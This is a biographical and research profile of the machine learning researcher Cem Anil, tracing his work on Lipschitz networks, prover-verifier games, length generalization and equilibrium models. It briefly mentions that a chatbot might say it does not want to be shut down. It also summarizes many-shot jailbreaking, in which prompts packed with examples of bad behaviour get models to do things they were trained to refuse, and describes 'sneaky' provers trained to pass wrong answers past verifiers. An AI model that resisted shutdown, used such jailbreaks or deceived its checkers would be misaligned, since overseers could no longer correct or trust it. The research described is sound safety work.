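# Cem Anil: education, career and research from Toronto to Anthropic

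## Education and posts: Toronto, NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic

Cem Anil is a machine learning researcher on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. He holds a doctorate from the University of Toronto. His best-known paper is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), on which he is the first of 34 authors. It showed that a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour could get the leading models of the time to do things they had been trained to refuse. Safety researchers also read his earlier work on networks with provable guarantees, on answers that a weaker system can check, and on why models that can solve short problems fail on longer ones.

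Anil describes his main interest as the robustness and generalization of large language models. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes, including when someone is trying to make it fail. Generalization is how well it performs on cases unlike those in its training, such as longer or harder problems. The two overlap. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary conversation but grants it at the end of a very strange prompt has failed at both. Anil also wants to derive scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's behaviour changes with quantities like its size, and use them to forecast dangerous capabilities. The rest of his public record consists of papers and brief profiles. All the papers have co-authors, so few opinions in them are his alone.

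### Engineering Science and a year at NVIDIA

According to his résumé (Anil, 2023), Anil studied for a Bachelor of Applied Science in Engineering Science at the University of Toronto from 2014 to 2019, specialising in robotics. He finished first in his class with a grade average of 3.98, which earned him the W.S. Wilson Medal for the programme's top graduate.

His earliest research was in the university's biophysics department. In 2015, under Bernhard Ross, he studied how preparing to make a sound affects the brain's response to it. He used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In 2016, under Anne Martel, he built a system of neural networks to outline metastatic brain tumours in three-dimensional scans. He won undergraduate research awards from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, in both years.

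Toronto's engineering students can spend a year in industry before they graduate, and Anil spent his at NVIDIA's Toronto office from 2017 to 2018. He worked under Gavriel State, applying machine learning to robot simulation, game design and animation. He also proposed a way to correct errors in time-series predictions, and he lists himself as the only inventor on the resulting patent application.

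Anil's best-known work from NVIDIA is probably *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), a workshop paper on which he is sixth of ten authors. The team trained a network to detect objects using computer-generated images. They varied the lighting, poses and surface textures at random, often unrealistically, so that the network would have to learn the essential features of the object. After some fine-tuning on real images, it did better than a network trained only on real images. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, recurs throughout Anil's later work on language models.

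### The doctorate and its two supervisors

Anil was working with Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto, before he became a doctoral student. One of their early projects was TimbreTron, a system that makes a recording of one instrument sound like another while keeping the pitch, rhythm and loudness. It turned the audio into an image-like map of frequencies over time, applied image style transfer to the map, and rebuilt the sound with a neural synthesizer. In tests, listeners recognized the new timbre. The paper first appeared in November 2018 and was part of the 2019 conference, although Anil lists it under the 2018 one. Another early project produced GroupSort networks, whose output provably cannot change much when the input changes a little.

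Anil began his doctorate in computer science in 2019, supported from 2020 to 2023 by a national graduate scholarship from NSERC. He names Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton as his supervisors, though they contributed very unequally to his published work.

Anil worked with Grosse throughout this period and lists him as an adviser on five projects: TimbreTron, two on provably robust networks, one on separating sounds, and one on networks that can solve harder problems if they run for longer. Grosse is also a co-author of the paper on prover-verifier games, in which a strong but untrusted network has to convince a weaker one of its answer. The Vector Institute's profile *Roger Grosse* lists his interests as AI alignment, the understanding of deep learning, and efficient second-order approximations for neural networks. Second-order methods use the curvature of a training objective as well as its slope.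 They later became relevant to safety by making it possible to estimate how single training examples influence a large language model, in a paper on which Grosse and Anil share lead authorship with a third researcher.

Hinton, who is far better known, is one of the founders of modern neural network research and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives his Toronto position as emeritus professor from 2014, and he worked half-time at Google until 2023. Anil lists him on only one project, an attempt in 2019 and 2020 to separate overlapping sounds with capsule networks. Hinton helped develop this kind of network, which bundles neurons into small groups, each meant to represent one object and its properties. Anil reports that such a network could separate notes and instruments that overlapped heavily in a spectrogram, and that he was scaling the method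 up, but he lists no paper from the project. Hinton is not a co-author of any paper that Anil lists. (A 2018 paper on distillation by "Anil, R." and Hinton is the work of a different Anil.) Hinton may have shaped Anil's research in conversation, as supervisors do, but the papers suggest that Grosse influenced it more, so it would be a mistake to read it as an extension of Hinton's.

Both supervisors also belong to the Vector Institute, an independent, non-profit AI research institute in Toronto that opened in 2017. Most accounts of Anil's training mention it alongside the university. Hinton is a co-founder and its chief scientific adviser, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*, and he describes the adviser's post as unpaid. Grosse is a founding member. The institute's faculty keep their university posts, and the university awards the degrees,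 so the two affiliations on Anil's Toronto papers refer to largely the same people.

Anil had a different adviser, Nisarg Shah, for one doctoral project, *Learning to Elect* (2021). He and Xuchan Bao contributed equally to the paper, which is about neural networks that choose a winner from a set of ballots. The networks could imitate existing voting rules or find new ones that nearly maximized a chosen measure of social welfare. They still performed well in larger elections and with voters unlike those in training.

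That last test is typical of Anil, who keeps asking, whether the subject is elections or sound, if a network still works outside the conditions it learned in. The group also worked on safety, apparently from early on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has a profile titled *Roger Grosse* that still calls him an assistant professor. In it, Grosse put prover-verifier games at the top of his group's safety research, as a way of giving networks an incentive to produce answers that are easy to check. Anil also files the project under AI safety, and dates its start to 2019, the year his doctorate began.

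Anil was still working on his doctorate in January 2023 and has since said that he completed it, but the thesis title and completion date are undocumented. Hinton's CV of July 2024 lists 37 completed doctorates, the latest being Jimmy Ba's from 2018, and does not include Anil's. However, an undated page by Hinton counts both Ba and Anil as current students, so Hinton evidently does not keep such lists up to date.

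### Google, 2021 to 2022

During his doctorate, Anil spent part of 2021 and 2022 as a student researcher at Google on the Blueshift team, which studied reasoning in language models. Behnam Neyshabur managed him. There he moved from small, purpose-built networks to large language models, which have been his main subject since.

He led one project there and contributed to another. The project he led studied length generalization, which is whether a model that has learned from short problems can solve longer ones. According to Anil, fine-tuning left severe deficiencies, while a prompt with a few worked examples and written-out steps brought large improvements. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. It relies on in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In-context learning later became the basis of many-shot jailbreaking,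 which uses harmful examples in the prompt.

Anil contributed to Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science. Its developers took a model trained on general text and trained it further on technical material. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that Minerva achieved the best results of the time on technical benchmarks without using a calculator or any other outside tool. The model correctly answered nearly a third of more than two hundred undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences. That was a strong result in 2022, though current models do far better. Anil is the eighth of fourteen authors and says only that he contributed to the project.

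Both Google papers and a third from his work in Toronto appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. By then Anil regularly reviewed for the field's main conferences, and he says he ranked among the top 10% of reviewers at two of them, in 2021 and 2022.

### Anthropic and the Toronto link

The date Anil joined Anthropic is undocumented. He listed no post there in January 2023, but by 2024 he was the first author of one of the company's most widely read safety papers. He describes himself as a research scientist on the Alignment Science team. Anthropic says its alignment researchers work to understand the risks of AI models and find ways to keep future ones safe. His job title may be out of date, because the newest paper he lists beside it is from October 2024 and no later source confirms the title or records a move.

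Anil continued to work with Toronto colleagues after he moved to Anthropic. The names listed last on a machine learning paper usually belong to the senior researchers who directed the work. On *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, they are Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both Toronto professors who also held posts at Anthropic.

Grosse, who supervised Anil's doctorate, lists his positions as associate professor at Toronto and member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where Anil also works. Grosse's work there is on training data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. He and Anil kept publishing together after they became colleagues.

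Duvenaud has been at Toronto since 2016 and is a co-founder of the Vector Institute. By his own account, he led Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team from June 2023 to October 2024. On his homepage, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, he calls his time at the company an "extended sabbatical". The five-person team was responsible for building tests to meet some of the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Whether Anil was on the team is undocumented, but he did work on tests of that general kind as a co-author of *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which lists Duvenaud last and Grosse shortly before him.

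Duvenaud seems to have become involved in Anil's work later than Grosse did. He lists two papers with Anil, both written at Anthropic in 2024, whereas Duvenaud and Grosse had been publishing together since 2013. A small group of Toronto researchers with long-standing ties thus came together again at Anthropic. It is impossible to say who brought whom, because only Duvenaud's arrival date is known.

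Grosse's current list of interesting problems includes how to get reliable information out of models that "we don't fully trust". Prover-verifier games date from Anil's time as a student in Toronto and were an early attempt at the same problem, using small networks and toy tasks.

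## Work at Toronto on provable robustness and checkable answers

Two of Anil's Toronto papers, on GroupSort networks and on prover-verifier games, deal with when people can rely on a network's output.

### Guarantees from a Lipschitz constant

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Training a network on such images helps, but the network is then known to resist only the attacks someone has tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how such defences tended to fail when better attacks appeared.

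A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. If a network's constant is K, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose K is 1, and for some image the digit 3 scores 5 and the runner-up, the digit 8, scores 2. The gap between the scores is 3. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, each score can move by at most ε, so the gap can shrink by at most 2ε. The answer therefore stays the same as long as ε is below 1.5. In general, the answer is safe while ε is below the gap divided by 2K. The scores are available once the network has run, so computing the guarantee takes almost no extra work.

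K is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit on K, but for an ordinary network this product is usually so large that the guarantee is useless. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

### Shrinking gradients and the GroupSort activation

Networks built this way stayed within the limit but could not represent even some very simple functions. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) explained why. Anil and James Lucas contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

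The problem is that the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with the input, can shrink as training passes it backwards through the layers. A layer with a constant of at most 1 can preserve the gradient's size or reduce it but never increase it, so losses accumulate. If each of ten layers keeps 90% of the gradient, only about 35% is left at the end. The finished network is then much flatter than the limit allows, so the gaps between scores are small and the guarantees are weak.

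Much of the loss comes from the activation function, the nonlinear step between one layer of weights and the next. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which makes the gradient zero there too. A ReLU layer can preserve the whole gradient only if all the numbers that matter are positive, but then it changes nothing and the network is linear. Anil and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks whose weight matrices cannot lengthen a vector and whose activation treats each number separately and never decreases. If such a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so these networks cannot represent the absolute value function, whose graph is a V.

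They saw the same effect in training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained networks that were allowed a constant of up to 10, but the ReLU network reached only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the units in a constrained ReLU network were positive for every input, so they contributed no nonlinear processing.

GroupSort, the activation they proposed instead, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort turns the vector (3, −1, −2, 0.5) into (−1, 3, −2, 0.5), whereas ReLU turns it into (3, 0, 0, 0.5) and loses two of the values. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient passes back at full size. GroupSort is still nonlinear, because each number's new position depends on the others in its group.

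A network with this activation can produce the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), whatever the sign of x. The last layer subtracts the first number from the second and divides by √2, which leaves |x|. No step has a Lipschitz constant above 1.

The weights must also preserve the gradient. To achieve this, the team used Björck orthonormalization, a 1971 algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a matrix towards the nearest one that preserves lengths. Two or three rounds per pass were enough for most of training, but the team used 15 or more at the end to make the limit strict.

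Artem Chernodub and Dimitri Nowicki had already proposed an activation equivalent to sorting in pairs in 2016. Anil and his co-authors explained why it matters for Lipschitz networks, and they proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on any closed and bounded region. The proof runs two networks side by side and sorts their outputs, which shows that the family of networks contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. The family also contains a function through any two points that the limit on slope allows. A variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem shows that any family with these two properties can approximate every such function.

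However, the proof limits the weights in a different way from the length-preserving matrices above, which were often easier to train. The team left open whether the result also holds for networks with those matrices, though they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) has since proved a similar result for a family of residual networks, in which layers add to their input instead of replacing it. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) shows that several other activations, including the absolute value, let Lipschitz-constrained networks represent exactly the same functions as sorting does.

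### Robustness in practice

In the clearest test of expressive power, the team fitted networks to a high-dimensional cone with a slope of 1, where a perfect fit would score 1. With 512 input dimensions, three-layer networks scored 0.46 using ReLU, 0.72 using sorting in pairs, and 1.00 using sorting across the entire layer, although the team found that full sorting was often harder to train.

To test robustness, they attacked MNIST classifiers with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of digits each network got wrong. The two Lipschitz networks shown are the ones trained for the larger of two score gaps.

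| Network | No attack | Pixels changed by up to 0.1 | Pixels changed by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 1.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lipschitz, ReLU | 16.9 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Lipschitz, GroupSort | 5.3 | 24.4 | 77.7 |
| Trained on attacked images | 1.4 | 15.1 | 99.7 |

Under the same constraint, GroupSort did far better than ReLU. It did worse than training on attacked images at the smaller attack size and better at the larger one, though the team noted that this training method needs bigger networks than the one they used for it. In the abstract, the team described the guarantees as coming "with little cost to accuracy". That is a fair description of the GroupSort network trained for the smaller gap, which got 1.9% wrong without an attack and 44.4% wrong at an attack size of 0.1. But it understates the loss of accuracy for the network in the table, whose error without an attack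 was more than three times that of an ordinary network.

These figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack could make them worse. The guaranteed accuracies call for more caution, because the paper states that an answer is safe when the gap exceeds Kε/2, while the general formula in Brau and colleagues requires 2Kε, four times as much. The printed condition looks like a slip, and the results in the table do not depend on it.

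GroupSort's robustness tests used fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Image recognition mostly relied on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Li, Haque and colleagues, with Anil as third of six authors, extended the method to convolutional networks in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019). They found that the set of length-preserving filters falls into many disconnected pieces, so training, which moves in small steps, cannot leave the piece it starts in. Doubling the number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer) solved this for the filters they could construct.

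The convolutional network did clearly better than the fully connected one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 72.2% of the images correctly and guaranteed a correct answer on 58.3% under any change to the image of total length up to 36/255, or about 0.14. The fully connected network's figures were 62.6% and 50.0%. On MNIST, the two networks performed almost equally well.

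Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report in *LipNeXt* (2026) that most networks of this kind still had at most 32 million parameters, largely because keeping the weight matrices length-preserving takes a lot of computation. Their own design reached one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a variant of the absolute value instead of sorting. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still presents GroupSort as a general-purpose activation for these networks. But Hu and colleagues also point out that attention, which is central to today's language models, has no simple Lipschitz limit. The guarantees therefore do not carry over to the models Anil studies now, and his later work on their robustness to jailbreaks is experimental.

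### The prover-verifier game

A Lipschitz guarantee shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a 3 for an 8 will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Anil, Zhang and colleagues addressed correctness in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Anil is the first of four authors, and the acknowledgements thank Hinton for comments.

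The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science. A powerful prover, whom nobody has reason to trust, tries to convince a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power. This can work because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, a good proof system has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
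- **Soundness:** if the right answer is "no", no prover can get the verifier to answer "yes".

In classical theory, people design the verifier's checks. Anil and his co-authors made both parties neural networks and hoped that training would produce the checks. The prover sees the problem and sends a message. The verifier sees the problem, or as much of it as its design allows, along with the message, and gives a probability for each answer. Training lowers two losses, averaged over many problems:

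- Verifier's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to the correct answer)
- Prover's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to "yes")

The networks have identical losses and cooperate when the correct answer is "yes", but they are opponents when it is "no". The verifier therefore benefits from a message only if it can check the claims in it.

The paper's main example is a picture of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels that contains one small plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier must decide whether there is a blue plus, but it can process only part of the picture and depends on the prover to direct it. In training, the two learn a procedure that nobody programmed. If there is a blue plus, the prover sends its position, and the verifier looks there and accepts. If there is none, the prover sends the position of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier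 looks there and rejects.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether the game leads to honest proofs depends on the order of play. A player's strategy is its full set of network weights, which fixes how it responds to every possible problem. Either the prover or the verifier can choose its strategy first, or both can choose at once. The problem can become known before, between or after these choices, which makes eight versions of the game. The team asked what happens at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy, given the order of play.

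Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three versions of the game. In two of these, every equilibrium is also such a protocol. In both, the verifier chooses before the problem is known and before the prover chooses. It must therefore account for the prover's best possible reply, so any weakness in its checks will increase its loss. If the verifier can choose a flawless set of checks, as the theorem assumes, doing so is the only way to bring its loss to zero.

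The other versions fail in one of three ways:

- **Trivial verifier:** in four versions, the verifier knows the problem before it chooses a strategy. It can simply adopt the strategy "always give this answer", with the right answer filled in, and needs no proof.
- **Flood-the-zone:** if the prover commits first and the problem comes last, informative messages work against the prover. They let the verifier answer "no" with certainty whenever that is correct, which makes the prover's loss infinite. With meaningless messages the verifier can only guess, and even odds cost the prover just one bit. So the prover's best strategy is to reveal nothing.
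- **Coordination problem:** if both choose at once and the problem comes last, honest proof is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores every message. Neither player can start a useful protocol alone.

A good equilibrium can exist without training finding it, and the team could prove convergence to one only for a much simpler problem, which Saminul Haque had suggested analyzing. The prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and sends either that bit or one of several meaningless symbols. When both players learn at once and the verifier learns faster, ordinary gradient descent reaches the honest protocol. When the prover leads, it ends up sending only meaningless symbols. For the verifier-first game, the team showed only that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

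### Trying to fool a frozen verifier

Solving the verifier-first game directly takes a lot of computation, so the experiments approximated simultaneous play by training the two networks in turns. High accuracy during training would have been little proof that the verifier worked, because it might have learned to recognize a giveaway in one particular prover's messages without checking anything.

The team therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they used a powerful optimizer to adjust the messages directly to be as convincing as possible. They ran the same tests on verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

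All the verifiers accepted every true "yes". On the one-bit task, the verifier from the game also rejected every false one, under both attacks. On the plus-sign task it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. The verifiers with cooperative partners scored 0 throughout: once the messages turned hostile, they accepted everything. (The tables label this score "precision", but it must be specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, as the captions have it. Precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true "yes".)

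The sharp contrast supports the paper's main claim that a verifier has to be trained against a dishonest prover. But the evidence is narrow. Both tasks are tiny, and the one-bit experiments ran on a laptop. The prover sends a single message, so the verifier can't ask questions. For the plus-sign task, the team reported results from the point in training where the verifier did best against optimized messages, which biases the 0.99 upward. They also warned that a system could behave unexpectedly if its training stops short of equilibrium.

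### From toy tasks to language models

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They credit Anil's paper with first connecting these games to AI alignment. Their prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

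The team also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the team trained a model for correct answers alone, its solutions became hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the game, the helpful prover ended up as easy to check as the original model and considerably more accurate. The most useful finding is that a small network could stand in for a hurried human, which surprised the team. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and with a verifier of equal size the solutions were hard to read.

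The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. They tried to avoid this gap by splitting the job between two models, as the OpenAI team had suggested. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their tests with small open models, this system answered 56.9% of problems correctly, almost matching the solver alone, while their version of the standard game reached 22.3%. However, they ran no tests with people, and they acknowledge that their standard prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

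Both language-model studies use school maths problems with known answers, because the training requires those answers to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It is still unclear whether the method works when nobody knows the answer, which is the case that matters most for safety.

Other researchers have stayed closer to the theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) groups Anil's paper with 2025 work by Hammond and Adam-Day on neural interactive proofs, which also examines when the equilibria of such games are valid proof systems. It notes that machine learning has mainly used these games in training, to make outputs easier to check. The "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues (2025) are instead checked during use. A fixed verifier, written by people, questions the model about every answer it gives. As in the classical theory, soundness must hold against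 every possible prover, but the model's success at proving its correct answers is only an average over many problems.

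## Work on how models generalize

Anil led two papers at NeurIPS 2022 on whether a model can solve harder problems than those it was trained on. In 2023 he co-led a third paper, which traced a model's outputs to its training data.

### Short problems in training, long ones in the test

Hard reasoning problems tend to be long, and long examples are scarce in real data, so a useful model should learn a method from short problems that also works on long ones. Anil led a project at Google to test whether language models do this, reported in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

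The team measured a problem's length by the number of steps that change some state. The simpler of their two tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. A person can do this at any length by reading the string from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. The other task used short Python programs in which each line sets a true-or-false variable, and the model had to give the final value of one variable.

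They fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits (an appendix gives 3 to 20) and the test strings up to 40. The training programs had 3 to 8 operations and the test programs up to 19. At every model size, accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them. On the longer programs, the models did about as well as one that could not have learned to follow the steps in order, because the lines of its training programs had been shuffled.

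The clearest failure came when every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied. Accuracy was 100% on strings with 10 to 20 ones, as in training, but no better than guessing outside that range. The team concluded that the models were counting all the 1s at once and had learned answers only for the counts they had seen. Ordinary testing would miss this problem, because networks with the same loss at familiar lengths performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

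### Where the written steps go wrong

An obvious remedy is a scratchpad, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the correct scratchpad is 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0. Each entry gives the parity so far (1 for odd, 0 for even), and the last entry is the answer.

Models fine-tuned to write scratchpads still failed on longer strings, and they made mistakes even in the early steps. They may never have learned to handle large distances between symbols, or they may have learned to stop too soon. The team padded the strings with dummy symbols to rule out both causes, but this helped only a little.

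They then hid everything the next step did not need. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0. The next entry depends only on the fourth input bit, which is 1, and the last entry written, which is 0, and together they give 1. When the model was shown only the two symbols it needed at each step, it generalized perfectly to longer strings. It could evidently do the step but not reliably find the right symbols among the distracting ones.

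Prompting worked much better. The team retold parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model extended the pattern to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. The table gives the team's own ratings of each method.

| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Improves with model size |
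|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and examples | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Examples and scratchpad | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect, depending on the task | Yes |

With all three methods combined, the error rate per step on the coin task stayed roughly constant throughout the solution. A constant rate of 1%, for example, would leave about 82% of 20-step solutions free of mistakes. Without examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned models' error rate jumped as soon as problems were longer than those in training.

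The team concluded that models learn some skills better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even with unlimited training data. The evidence comes mainly from parity, which is limited support for such a strong claim. The model started out weak on the programs, and fine-tuning it on more examples made little difference. Even on the coin task, it did badly when the prompt used a more artificial format.

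### Length generalization since 2022

Later work has confirmed that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, struggle with sequences longer than those they were trained on. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), they scored close to chance on sequences twice as long as any in training, even when they wrote out their steps.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, bounds how long the training examples must be, based on the complexity of the underlying rule. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers that write out their steps, using a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, can learn a method that works at every length only for problems in TC⁰, a class that highly parallel circuits can solve. Parity is in that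 class, so this limit does not explain LaMDA's failure on it. The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, and they found that "signpost" tokens helped in practice. The coin-flip prompts of 2022 numbered every step, which may have helped in the same way, though Anil's team reported no test without the numbers.

The practical advice to supply worked examples is now out of date, because since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. This training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and it has produced models that solve far longer problems than LaMDA could. The 2022 result is therefore best read as a finding about fine-tuning on fixed solutions to short problems.

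### Networks that run until they settle

Anil's other 2022 paper dealt with harder problems by changing the network instead of the prompt. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle et al., 2022) studied networks that can compute for longer when a problem is harder. Anil, Ashwini Pokle and Kaiqu Liang contributed equally.

An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed series of different layers. An equilibrium model applies the same layer, f, again and again to an internal state, z, and feeds in the input, x, each time. Ideally it stops when the state no longer changes:

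z* = f(x, z*)

Extra repetitions are useful only if they bring the state closer to the right answer. The team suspected that this depends on path independence, meaning that the network ends up in the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. For example, repeating the rule "add 1, then halve" leads towards 1 whether it starts from 9 (5, 3, 2 and so on) or from 0 (0.5, 0.75 and so on). The rule "add 1" is path dependent, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps.

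A layer whose Lipschitz constant with respect to the state is below 1 would guarantee path independence, since every repetition would bring any two states closer together. Because this limit might have restricted what the networks could represent, the team did not impose it and instead measured path independence after training. They ran a network on several inputs, reran it on each input starting from another input's final state, and compared the directions of the new and original final states. A score of 1 means the two directions are identical.

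One of the main tasks, prefix sums, again requires the network to compute parity, but at every position in the string. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. In the other task, they trained on 9-by-9 mazes and had to solve larger ones. The table compares a path-independent network with a path-dependent one on each task.

| Test | Network | Path-independence score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
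| 13-by-13 mazes | Path-independent | 1.00 | 100 |
| 13-by-13 mazes | Path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.1 |
| 64-bit strings | Path-independent | 0.99 | 100 |
| 64-bit strings | Path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.7 |

The team also searched for starting states that would mislead the networks. Accuracy fell to 0% for both path-dependent networks and stayed at 100% for the others.

Across many networks with different training settings, the score correlated strongly with accuracy on a mix of familiar and harder problems. The team showed this in plots but gave no coefficient. The correlation could also have another cause, such as the number of repetitions used in training. In the table, the path-independent networks had trained with 32 repetitions and the others with 8 or 15.

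The team therefore tried to change path independence directly by retraining 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways:

- **Random starts:** they started half of the training examples from random noise, which raised both the score and accuracy.
- **Random depth:** they varied the number of repetitions during training, which also raised both.
- **A penalty:** they penalized networks for reaching similar final states from different starts, which lowered both.

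Some of the networks with random starts had trained with only six repetitions and did poorly when they stopped after six. When they ran for longer, they were perfect on 32-bit strings and nearly perfect on longer ones. These experiments make it much more likely that path independence itself matters, but they cover only one task, and each intervention may have changed the networks in other ways too. The correlation also appeared on three other tasks, including recognizing blurred digits.

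### Looped transformers

Researchers have since used the same basic design in language models, usually called looped transformers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes Huginn-3.5B, a model by Geiping and colleagues that does better on reasoning tests when it repeats a block of layers up to 50 times. At 50 repeats, it uses as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Each loop adds delay and, with the standard way of storing intermediate results, takes more memory.

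Anil and his co-authors argued that a path-independent network must receive its input again at every repetition, or it would lose information about the problem. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proved a related result, that without this repeated input, the states in which a looped network settles cannot depend strongly on the input. Varying the number of loops during training also still seems useful. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), models trained this way learned longer chains of reasoning than models trained with a fixed number of loops.

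There is less support for the hope that a network can solve harder problems simply by running for longer. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), every model did best with exactly the number of loops used in its training, and one trained with 9 loops became much worse at 12. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) returns to the 32-bit prefix-sum task. Its looped transformers failed on all longer strings when the number of loops grew only with the logarithm of the string's length. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantees on how far a trained looped transformer can go beyond its training depth and when more loops start to make it worse. Path independence was a good early account of why some networks benefit from more computation, but it has not made that benefit reliable in language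 models. Most reasoning models now use their extra computation to write text instead.

### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

The 2022 papers used models' mistakes to infer what the models had learned. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) looked for the training examples that influenced a given output. For example, a chatbot that says it does not want to be shut down may be copying a passage from its training data or combining ideas from many sources.

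An influence function estimates how an output would change if a given example were added to the training data. Retraining the model for every example would be far too expensive, so the method approximates the effect with a formula:

Influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and z for the training example. The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the model's loss on that example, which shows how the example pushes the parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training objective. Its inverse converts the push into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the curvature is lower. ∇f(θ) shows how that movement affects f, the quantity of interest, which in this study was the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer.

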